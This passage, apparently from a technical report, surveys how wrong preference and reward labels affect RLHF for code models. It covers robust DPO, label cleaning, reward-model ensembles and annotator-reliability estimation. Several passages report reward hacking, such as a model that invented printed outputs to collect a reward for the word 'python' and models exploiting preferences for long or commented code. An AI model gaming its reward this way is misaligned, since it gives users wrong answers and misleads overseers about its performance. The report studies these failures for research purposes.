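| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

This is bad for code because flips shrink the gap for a nearly unanimous verdict about a bug by a larger fraction than the gap for a mild style preference. The bug in the last row counts eleven times as much as the style preference in the first row without flips, but less than six times as much with them.

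More labels can make up for random flips. Recovering p from q means dividing by 1 − 2e, which magnifies the sampling error by the same factor. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the same precision requires about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. The increase is larger for lopsided pairs, because flips also make nearly unanimous labels more variable. When 90% of judges prefer B, a flip rate of 0.2 means almost six times as many labels are needed.

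### Errors that depend on the code

Labeling errors concentrated on one kind of pair can do much more harm than random errors at the same average rate. Suppose annotators choose the working program 95% of the time on four-fifths of pairs, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where the broken program is longer and has more comments. The average error rate is 16%. Random flips at that rate would leave the order of every pair intact, but here the reward model learns the wrong order for a fifth of the pairs. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, because 60% of annotators would still choose the broken program on those pairs.

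Tuning then amplifies the error, as it did when NVIDIA's tuned model more than tripled the length of its answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this kind of error in a fully controlled setting. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, rewarding each correct answer, and deliberately added errors to the rewards. Random errors mostly slowed training, and the models reached a similar final accuracy.

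They also tried giving the full reward to any answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", the model's accuracy rose but levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for accurate rewards. With "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, because the model started writing Python-like code and making up the number that the code would have printed. These accuracies are from *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

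Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers in which the rewarded phrase tends to appear. If the starting model already uses the phrase often and those answers are worse than average, rewarding the phrase trains the model to give bad answers. If they are better than average, the model's performance usually levels off, because it already gets the full reward and improving further would not increase it. By this reasoning, annotators' preference for comments would be more likely to limit a code model's improvement than to ruin the model, because commented code is probably no worse than other code.

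The error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to how much damage the errors did. In one experiment, wrong answers close to the right one also earned the reward. When the researchers restricted this to wrong answers on one side of the right one, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. Even when every correct answer in English got a reward of 0, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

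### Corrupting preference labels on purpose

Robotics researchers had already tested the effects of wrong preference labels when Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), a team at Google, did so for language models in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using summaries and chat. They trained a large model on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. They used it to label pairs of outputs from a smaller model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and tuned the smaller model on them with DPO. They measured success by how often the large model preferred the tuned model's output to the starting model's.

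Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though tuning still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong. The formula for random flips also predicts that added errors do more harm when the error rate is already high. Going from 10% to 20% raises the number of labels needed from 1.6 to 2.8 times the number needed with no errors, while going from 35% to 45% raises it from 11 to 100 times.

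Gao and colleagues tested three types of label error: uniform flips, flips that are more likely when two outputs are close in quality, and random errors in each output's score. They conclude that the rate of errors matters but the type doesn't. None of the three types favours a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that a model could learn to exploit.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for errors already in the data. They trained ten reward models on the same human chat preferences, each time in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average favoured the rejected answer despite training on the opposite label.

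Many of these labels were probably wrong. When the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs, it agreed with the human label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. New reward models trained only on the lowest tenth of the data, or only on the next tenth, did worse than chance, and flipping the labels fixed this. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, but these results are stronger evidence of wrong labels than disagreement alone.

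Getting the strength of a preference wrong seems to matter much less than getting its direction wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a 2026 paper on labels that record how strong a preference is, deliberately corrupted labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Moving half of the labels along the scale, presumably by one step, lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 82.9%. Replacing half of them with random labels lowered it to 75.7%. A random label has the right direction about half the time, so replacing half of the labels resembles flipping 25% of them.

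### Experiments on code

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds or removes errors in human preference labels and then trains a code model on the altered labels. Recent work on noisy preferences, such as *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), uses dialogue, summaries and general requests. The closest experiments on code corrupt test results or correct human mistakes in reference answers.

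In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks from MBPP and flipped some of the test results. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of programs for each task. Each program's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

With accurate rewards, the model's programs scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems, where 1 means passing every test. When each flip reversed the results of all the programs for a task, the score dropped on average by less than 0.01 at flip rates up to 20%, by 0.02 at 30%, and steeply at 40%. The margins of error allow for somewhat larger drops, about 0.03 at a flip rate of 20%.

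Separate flips for each program did more damage than flips of whole groups. At a flip rate of only 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 without flips. There were only two training runs with separate flips, but the difference makes sense. If all eight programs for a task fail and an error turns one failure into a pass, that program gets a signal of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a broken program. If the error reverses all eight, their rewards are still equal and they have no effect on training. An annotator's slips affect one item at a time, so they resemble the more harmful separate flips.

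False passes also seem to cost more than false failures. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes rewards by

$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-failure rate}$$

which equals 1 − 2e when the two rates are the same. Gupta and Joshi report its results for a model trained on coding tasks with J at 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for accurate rewards.

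Errors from real tests don't average out, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on the same 250 tasks with two different test suites. One was MBPP's original suite, with about three tests per task, and the other had roughly a hundred stricter tests per task. Zhang ran the training with five random seeds for each suite.

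The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the false passes Zhang checked were real bugs. But the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. Two other small models gave similar results.

This result differs from the planted-word experiments because saying "Certainly" worked on every arithmetic problem, whereas the wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests were specific to each task. The model had no general trick to learn, and it was already making the same mistakes before training. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the studies they survey that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger the error. A model can learn to exploit a preference for long or heavily commented code. Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or for training beyond the 400 steps in the main comparison.

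The best evidence on human mistakes comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which used a dataset of questions paired with human-written SQL database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of the queries by hand, with one author proposing corrections and another verifying them, and found errors in 372. Five models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

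These errors probably did more harm than MBPP's weak tests because a wrong reference query can make every correct answer fail, while correct programs still earn the reward under a weak test. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a milder version of the same problem, in which a test requires a message to have exact wording that the task never specifies. Training then favours the programs that happen to match it.

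In mathematics, earlier researchers had found that models learned surprisingly well from answers that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right. When they removed the right answers, training on the wrong ones lowered accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 9%. Five modified training algorithms, including some designed to correct for noise, did no better than ordinary GRPO when half of the answers were wrong.

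### Label smoothing and the corrected loss

The simplest way to allow for wrong labels is label smoothing, which treats each label as right with probability 1 − e instead of as certain. If L is the ordinary Bradley-Terry or DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the smoothed loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L + e\,L'$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose a corrected loss that looks very similar:

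$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

The DPO version of this correction is called robust DPO, or rDPO. Averaged over random label flips at rate e, its loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. In the example from the start of the report, B's score was 0.8 higher than A's, so the ordinary loss was 0.37 for a correct label and 1.17 for a reversed one. When e is 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.10 for the correct label and 1.44 for the reversed one. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.37, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

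The minus sign makes a large difference. If many annotators label a pair that 90% of careful judges would decide for B, and a fifth of the labels are reversed, the three losses lead to these gaps:

| Loss, with e set to 0.2 | Preference rate it fits | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed | 64% | 0.59 |
| Corrected | 90% | 2.20 |

Smoothing therefore shrinks a score gap that the flipped labels have already shrunk. It is useful because it limits overconfidence. When each pair has only one label, the ordinary loss keeps pushing the two scores apart, even if the label is wrong, whereas the smoothed loss stops pushing once the predicted preference reaches 1 − e.

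In ordinary DPO, the weight of an update lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model fits the label. The corrected loss adds a constant to this weight, e/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, so updates continue even after the model fits the label. The constant is 0.33 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 2 at 0.4. Wrong labels get this extra weight too, so the method relies on correct labels outnumbering them.

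The correction also relies on knowing e, and on e being the same for every pair. If the true rate is 0.2 but the developer sets it to 0.3, the corrected loss has a target preference rate of (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 110% in the example. No gap can produce a rate above 100%, so training would keep widening the gap.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tuned a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the preference labels flipped at random. The reviews' automatic sentiment score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the correction, the same as after training on clean labels. On real chat preferences with e set to 0.1, the correction again did best and smoothing did worst.

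Results on other real labels are less encouraging. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tuned Llama 3 8B on four preference datasets without adding any errors and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The corrected loss scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four, for example 5.81 against 6.51 on HelpSteer2. Either a badly chosen flip rate or the uneven spread of real errors could explain this.

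Newer methods therefore estimate the probability that a label is flipped separately for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) bases this estimate on features such as how strongly the prediction of the model being trained contradicts the label. This assumes that the model's prediction is usually right when the two conflict. If most annotators share a bias, the model learns it, and the few careful annotators' labels are treated as mistakes, much as Wong and Tan's method marks down students who disagree with the crowd.

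The estimates are also fairly rough. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset and checked whether its method could find them. Given one flipped and one unchanged pair, the method rated the flipped pair as more likely to be mislabeled 73% of the time. The average estimated flip probability was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for unchanged ones. Because there were four times as many unchanged pairs, they accounted for over 60% of the sum of these probabilities, though some of them may have had wrong labels to begin with.

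### Dropping or flipping suspect labels

Developers can also clean the labels before training. Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of doing this. The best method overall used six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of the models scored the rejected answer higher. The table shows the average score of the tuned model's answers on each dataset.

| Treatment of the labels | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
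|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing the suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels did worse than no cleaning on three. Yeh and Li inspected some of these pairs and found many vague requests with two poor answers, for which neither label is useful.

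Flipping is also risky because some suspect labels are correct. If 60% of them are wrong, flipping them all leaves 40% wrong. At that error rate, a label is worth only (1 − 0.8)², or 4%, of a clean one, so removing it instead loses almost nothing. If 84% are wrong, as GPT-4's verdicts on the most suspect chat pairs would imply, a flipped label is worth about 46% of a clean one. *RLTHF* (2025) also found that flipping suspect labels improved the tuned model on two datasets. One was Anthropic-HH, the only dataset in Yeh and Li's comparison on which flipping helped.

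The scores come from a single reward model, which may share biases with the six used for the cleaning, so part of the improvement could reflect agreement among reward models. As a partial check, Yeh and Li had people compare 50 answers, and these human judgements largely agreed with GPT-4o's.

Another approach is to keep only the pairs with a clear difference in quality. Gao and colleagues found that this helped considerably when errors were concentrated among close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. They measured the difference in quality with the same model that defined the correct labels, which no real project can do.

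These filters all depend on the cleaner making different mistakes from the annotators. For code, this is doubtful when spotting a problem takes specialist knowledge. If reward models score tidy code higher, their votes would remove the label of the one engineer who noticed that a tidy program was insecure.

### Several reward models at once

Developers can also tune the code model against an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores they combine. If each of M reward models has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of

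$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging ten reward models cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single model's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 55%, and adding more models can't bring it below half. High correlations are common, at least among model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44.

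Ensembles of reward models work fairly well against random label noise. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small reward models trained with 25% of their labels wrong were vulnerable to reward hacking when used alone. A model tuned against an ensemble stayed close to its peak quality even after a long PPO run, and ensembles still helped with 35% of the labels wrong. Different reward models fit random errors differently, so combining them cancels out some of the damage.

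Ensembles of reward models don't help much with a bias in the labels themselves, since every member learns it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also treats these shared errors as the limit of what averaging can fix.

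A remedy for shared bias must add information that the biased labels lack. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed rewards with accurate ones. When the flaw had only made training level off, using accurate rewards in one step out of ten was enough to remove most of the damage. When the flaw had caused a collapse, they had to use accurate rewards in every other step. The models usually kept the habit the flawed rewards had taught them, but they also learned to answer correctly.

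## Dividing a labelling budget among annotators and code samples

Developers can also try to buy more accurate labels instead of correcting for wrong ones during training. Suppose a project can afford 3,000 preference labels. It could have three annotators compare each of 1,000 pairs of programs and take the majority vote, or it could collect one label for each of 3,000 pairs. The first plan produces fewer wrong labels, but the second covers more code.

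For training, the second plan is usually better, as long as pairs are cheap to produce and labelling errors are mostly random. Neither plan helps much when annotators overlook the same flaws, which is common with code.

### Three labels or one

If three annotators err independently and each is right with probability p, their majority vote is right with probability

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers the cases where all three are right, and the second covers the cases where exactly two are. A label with a random error rate of e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of an error-free label. On this basis, the last two columns compare the value of the two plans in error-free labels.

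| Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | 1,000 pairs, three labels each | 3,000 pairs, one label each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 88 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 323 | 480 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 627 | 1,080 |

Single labels do better in every row. Voting does worse partly because it gives a 3–0 and a 2–1 result the same label. The rule also assumes that careful judges would often disagree. When one program plainly works and the other doesn't, random errors do more harm, and the two plans perform about equally well at an accuracy of 0.8.

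The table leaves out the cost of preparing pairs. If that cost is significant, it favours redundancy, which needs fewer pairs. By the same rule, three labels per pair are better value than one once a pair costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label at an accuracy of 0.6, 1.0 times at 0.7 or 1.7 times at 0.8. A model can write two short programs for a few cents, while a developer's label costs $2 or more, so coverage should be better for exercises like those in CodePrefBench. Redundancy may be better if an engineer has to write each task and set up a repository to run it in. It also makes sense for test sets, where a wrong label distorts the score of every model evaluated.

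Experiments on other tasks support this. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared two ways of using 12,000 labels on four language tasks, including recognising offensive statements and answering questions about news articles. Labelling 12,000 items once beat labelling 4,000 items three times on every task and with all three models they trained. The differences were modest. On offensive statements, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached the same conclusion for image labels and proved that single labels are better when the annotators' quality is above a threshold.

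Nobody seems to have compared labelling many pairs once with labelling fewer pairs several times for preference data, although the data to do so exist. MultiPref, a set of 10,461 general chat comparisons, has four labels per pair, drawn from 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. Researchers could train one reward model on a single label from every pair and another on all four labels from a quarter of the pairs.

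Adding more pairs helps only if their labels contain new and mostly correct information. The closest evidence on preferences comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data hardly improved the reward model. With 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A project must also choose between paying students and experts. If a student's label costs a tenth as much as a perfect one, ten student labels are worth more than one perfect label when the student is right over 66% of the time, again assuming random errors. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this trade-off on five language tasks, with weak labels at 10 cents and good ones at a dollar. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between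 $64 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. Consistent errors in the weak labels could explain this pattern.

### When three annotators miss the same bug

Here are two Python functions that add a tag to a list and create a new list if the caller doesn't supply one.

```python
# Program A
def add_tag(tag, tags=[]):
    tags.append(tag)
    return tags

# Program B
def add_tag(tag, tags=None):
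    if tags is None:
        tags = []
    tags.append(tag)
    return tags
```

Program A has a bug. Python creates the default list only once, when it defines the function, so a second call without a list also returns the tags from the first call. Three annotators who don't know this will probably all prefer A, because it is shorter and looks fine, and so vote unanimously for the wrong program.

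Suppose 15% of pairs contain a bug that none of the annotators know about, so they all label those pairs wrong. On the other pairs, each annotator is right 94% of the time, independently of the others. Each annotator's overall accuracy is then 80%, the same as in the last row of the earlier table.

| | Independent errors | 15% of pairs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 80% | 80% |
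| Two annotators agree | 68% | 91% |
| The majority of three is right | 90% | 84% |
| A unanimous vote is wrong | 1.5% | 17% |

Two extra labels per pair now add four percentage points instead of ten, and no number of annotators could get past 85%. The second row is easy to misread because shared errors raise agreement. A project manager who looks only at agreement would conclude that the second group is much better.

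### Reliability without known answers

If some annotators know about default lists and others don't, project organizers would want to give the first group's labels more weight. Honeypots can identify these annotators, but each one uses a label on a pair whose answer is already known. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) offered a way to avoid this by estimating error rates without known answers, which the paper needed for patient records.

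In its simplest form, with one reliability per annotator, the method works like this:

1. Guess the better program in each pair by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's reliability as the share of these guesses that their labels match.
3. Recalculate the probability that each program is better, weighting every vote by the log-odds of the annotator's reliability, as cRLHF does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

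Suppose five annotators label seven pairs:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A | A (98%) |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B | B (98%) |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A | A (98%) |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | A | B | B (96%) |
| 5 | A | A | B | A | B | A | A (96%) |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | B | B | B (96%) |
| 7 | A | A | B | B | B | B | A (94%) |

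Annotators 1 and 2 match the majority on six of the seven pairs, so their estimated reliability is 86% and their votes each get a weight of log 6, or 1.79. The other three match it on four pairs, which gives 57% and a weight of 0.29. On pair 7, the two votes for A add up to 3.58 and the three for B add up to 0.86. The method favours A despite the majority vote for B, and gives A a 94% chance of being better.

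In the next round, the estimates for annotators 1 and 2 rise to 97% and those for the others fall to 44%. They eventually settle at 100% and 43%. Seven pairs are far too few to show that anyone is always right, so a real project would need many more labels per person or a correction like Berend and Kontorovich's.

The table could also mean that annotators 1 and 2 took the same course and learned the same wrong rules. Their labels would look identical to those of two experts, so the method would rate them just as reliable.

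Dawid and Skene's full method gives each annotator a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, instead of a single reliability. Write C_tk for the chance that an annotator answers k when the right answer is t, and q_t for how common answer t is. The two steps that alternate are then

$$P_i(t) \propto q_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i P_i(t)\,[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i P_i(t)}$$

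where y_ij is annotator j's answer on item i and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is k and 0 otherwise. Each round also sets q_t to the average of P_i(t). For preference labels with randomly assigned sides, the single number is usually enough. For line labels the full version is much better, because it separates missed errors from false alarms.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a theoretical example in which most of the crowd answers at random, so that majority voting fails even with unlimited labels, while Dawid and Skene's estimator quickly finds the right answers. But in practice, as Khetan and colleagues point out, projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and the gain over a majority vote is then small. With one label per item, the standard method breaks down because each label is its own majority,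 which makes every annotator look perfect.

### From patient records to preferences

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied the same idea to preference labels for training simulated robots, but used the Spectral Meta-Learner instead of Dawid and Skene's repeated steps. This method extends the calculation that estimated the reliability of BigCodeArena's voters from agreement rates alone. For a whole crowd, it uses a standard matrix calculation (the leading eigenvector of the covariances between the annotators' votes) to give each annotator a voting weight proportional to 2p − 1, where p is their reliability.

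Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people. Most members were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. The weighted vote beat a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by up to 4 percentage points, and the gain was larger when members differed more in skill. In a crowd where the weighted vote had a 4-point advantage, robots trained on its labels also performed better. But the simulated people were designed to make errors independently, and each labelled every pair, which most code projects could not afford.

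In one of their experiments, eleven simulated users wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump. The weights separated the two groups roughly at zero, with the minority below it, so the minority's votes counted against what they wanted. This can reveal that a crowd has two different preferences. But if the minority in a code-labelling task were the only annotators who understood security, the same calculation would reverse their labels.

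More recently, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, ran Dawid and Skene's method on MultiPref, which contains real people's labels of chatbot answers, with "tie" as a third possible answer. The annotators' average reliability was 0.646, compared with 0.33 for random clicking. Some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The method counted 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12% under ordinary vote-counting. Huang and colleagues left the ties out of training and gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agreed.

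With Llama 3 8B, this raised the DPO-trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a Qwen model, it lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, though scores on a second benchmark rose slightly.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. The method also helped on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which doesn't record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed labels as one person's, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on. They found differences between these positions, so the positions may contain some information, but removing contested pairs could explain much of the gain. On MultiPref, removing the pairs about which annotators felt least confident achieved about half of the method's improvement, raising the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%.

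Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid the need for several labels per pair by using the model in training as the second opinion, as Khetan and colleagues had done for images. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability m of being better and the annotator's reliability is p, the probability that the label is right is

$$w = \frac{mp}{mp + (1-m)(1-p)}$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen program only a 30% chance of being better. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the label still has a 79% chance of being right, but at 0.6 the chance drops to 39%. Training weights each label by this probability, w, and an annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels. On MultiPref, this method raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to give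 wrong labels high weights.

### Why code breaks the assumptions

Most of these methods assume that annotators make independent errors given the right answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes Dawid and Skene's model as a simplified version of reality, but one that has proved very useful. The independence assumption is less realistic for code than for many other tasks, because if one programmer misses a bug, others are likely to miss it too.

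The methods also assume that a person is equally reliable on every item. Suppose an annotator is right on 95% of Python pairs and 55% of JavaScript pairs, and labels equal numbers of each. Her overall reliability is 75%, which gives all her votes a weight of 1.10. Her Python votes should get 2.94 and her JavaScript votes 0.20. A colleague who is right 80% of the time in both languages would outvote her on Python, even though she is much more reliable there.

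Estimating each annotator's reliability separately for each language would fix this, but it needs a lot of labels. MultiPref's annotators gave about 184 labels each. If those were spread evenly over 14 languages, the number in HelpSteer3-Preference, there would be about 13 per language, and a reliability estimate of 70% could be off by 25 points. Splitting the labels again by type of bug would leave very few in each group. A compromise might be to group similar languages and pull each annotator's estimates towards their overall average.

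### Sending labels where they matter

The cheapest improvement is to collect a third label for a pair only when the first two annotators disagree. The result is the same as a majority of three, because a third label can't overturn two that agree. At an accuracy of 0.8, two annotators disagree on 32% of pairs, so each pair needs an average of 2.32 labels, and 3,000 labels cover 1,293 pairs instead of 1,000.

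*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) generalises this rule by adding labels to an image until the estimated confidence is high enough. In simulations, the same budget then covered roughly 23% to 50% more images. The weakness is that labelling stops once annotators agree, so if two annotators both preferred the faulty tag function, no more labels would be collected.

Chen and colleagues used a model to choose which items to check. They bought single labels for 10,000 items, trained a model on them, and spent the last 2,000 labels on two more opinions for each of the 1,000 items that looked most suspicious. Choosing the items on which the trained model had the largest loss worked best. Compared with spending the whole budget on single labels, this raised the average score from 81.5 to 81.6 on offensive statements and from 58.7 to 59.1 on a task about whether one sentence follows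 from another. The gain is very small for the extra work, although the method does beat buying three labels for every item.

Matching people to tasks could help much more. Take the annotator who is good at Python and poor at JavaScript, and a colleague with the opposite strengths. If the project assigns code pairs at random, 75% of their labels are right, and each label is worth 0.25 of an error-free one. If each annotator sees only pairs in their better language, accuracy rises to 95% and the value to 0.81. Asking people which languages they know would therefore help as much as tripling the budget. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes a more formal version, which chooses the pair and the annotator together and allows each annotator's skill to vary with the subject. It proves that this gives better reward estimates than choosing only the pair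 or only the annotator.

A third option is to label pairs for which the reward model predicts a nearly even preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one sample is preferred. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 for a 95–5 prediction, so a label on the evenly split pair should provide about five times as much information. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted gaps work best, and that spending more of the budget in the early rounds of training helps.

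That study used a synthetic judge, however, and assumed that every pair costs the same to label, whereas people find close pairs harder. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that label accuracy depends on the gap in quality as well as on the annotator's ability. A reward model's prediction can also be uncertain because two programs are equally good, in which case the label is nearly random. For code, this strategy might spend the budget on pairs like CodePrefBench's security pairs, most of which the developers called equal.

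### RLTHF: people correct the model judge

*RLTHF*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, combines several of these ideas. A model judge labels everything first, and people check only the pairs that it probably got wrong. One round works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was trained on.
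3. At the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model contradicts the label most strongly, they flip the label automatically. People relabel the pairs just above these.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on pairs from the top of the ranking. The doubtful middle is partly left out.

In each round, people label another 4% of the working set. The working set is a quarter of the data, and the final reward model labels the rest.

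The researchers tested this on 161,000 chat comparisons and 93,000 comparisons of summaries:

| | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs labelled by people | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate of the tuned model, GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
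| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates compare each tuned model with the one it started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Per human label, targeting raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection did on chat and 5.3 times as much on summaries. The training recipe also matters. In a separate chat test that started from a weaker judge, accuracy reached 87.7% after five rounds, but only 75.8% when the researchers didn't repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful pairs. Without any human labels, it stayed at about 75%.

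These numbers overstate the method's performance, because nobody labelled anything during the experiment. The "human" labels came from existing datasets. The researchers had trained a reward model on all of the original labels, then flipped the 25% of chat labels and 20% of summary labels that contradicted its predictions. The resulting labels all matched one reward model's predictions, so they must be easier for another reward model to learn than the original labels. Producing them also took a human label for every pair, whereas a project that bought only 6% of the labels would get them with their original errors.

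For code, the greater danger is wrong labels at the top of the ranking. If a model judge consistently favours padded or heavily commented programs, the reward model learns the same bias, and the wrong labels end up among the most trusted. *RLTHF* has people check fewer than 0.1% of these top-ranked pairs, mainly to confirm that the judge is following the task instructions. A project on code should probably check more, and choose the pairs at random. If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

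### Uni-RLHF: instructions, examples and a filter

All of this assumes annotators understand what they are supposed to judge. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built an open platform for collecting human feedback and tested how much simple quality checks help. About 100 paid crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning compared short clips of simulated robots, cars and video games.

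The platform can choose clips at random, by how much the reward model's predictions diverge, by how recent they are or by a rule the project supplies. Workers can compare two clips, compare them on separate qualities such as speed and stride length, rate a single clip, mark important objects or mark key moments. Marking a key moment resembles labelling a line, since it records where something happened. The platform converts every kind of answer into a standard format and stores it in a shared database, which lets many people work at once.

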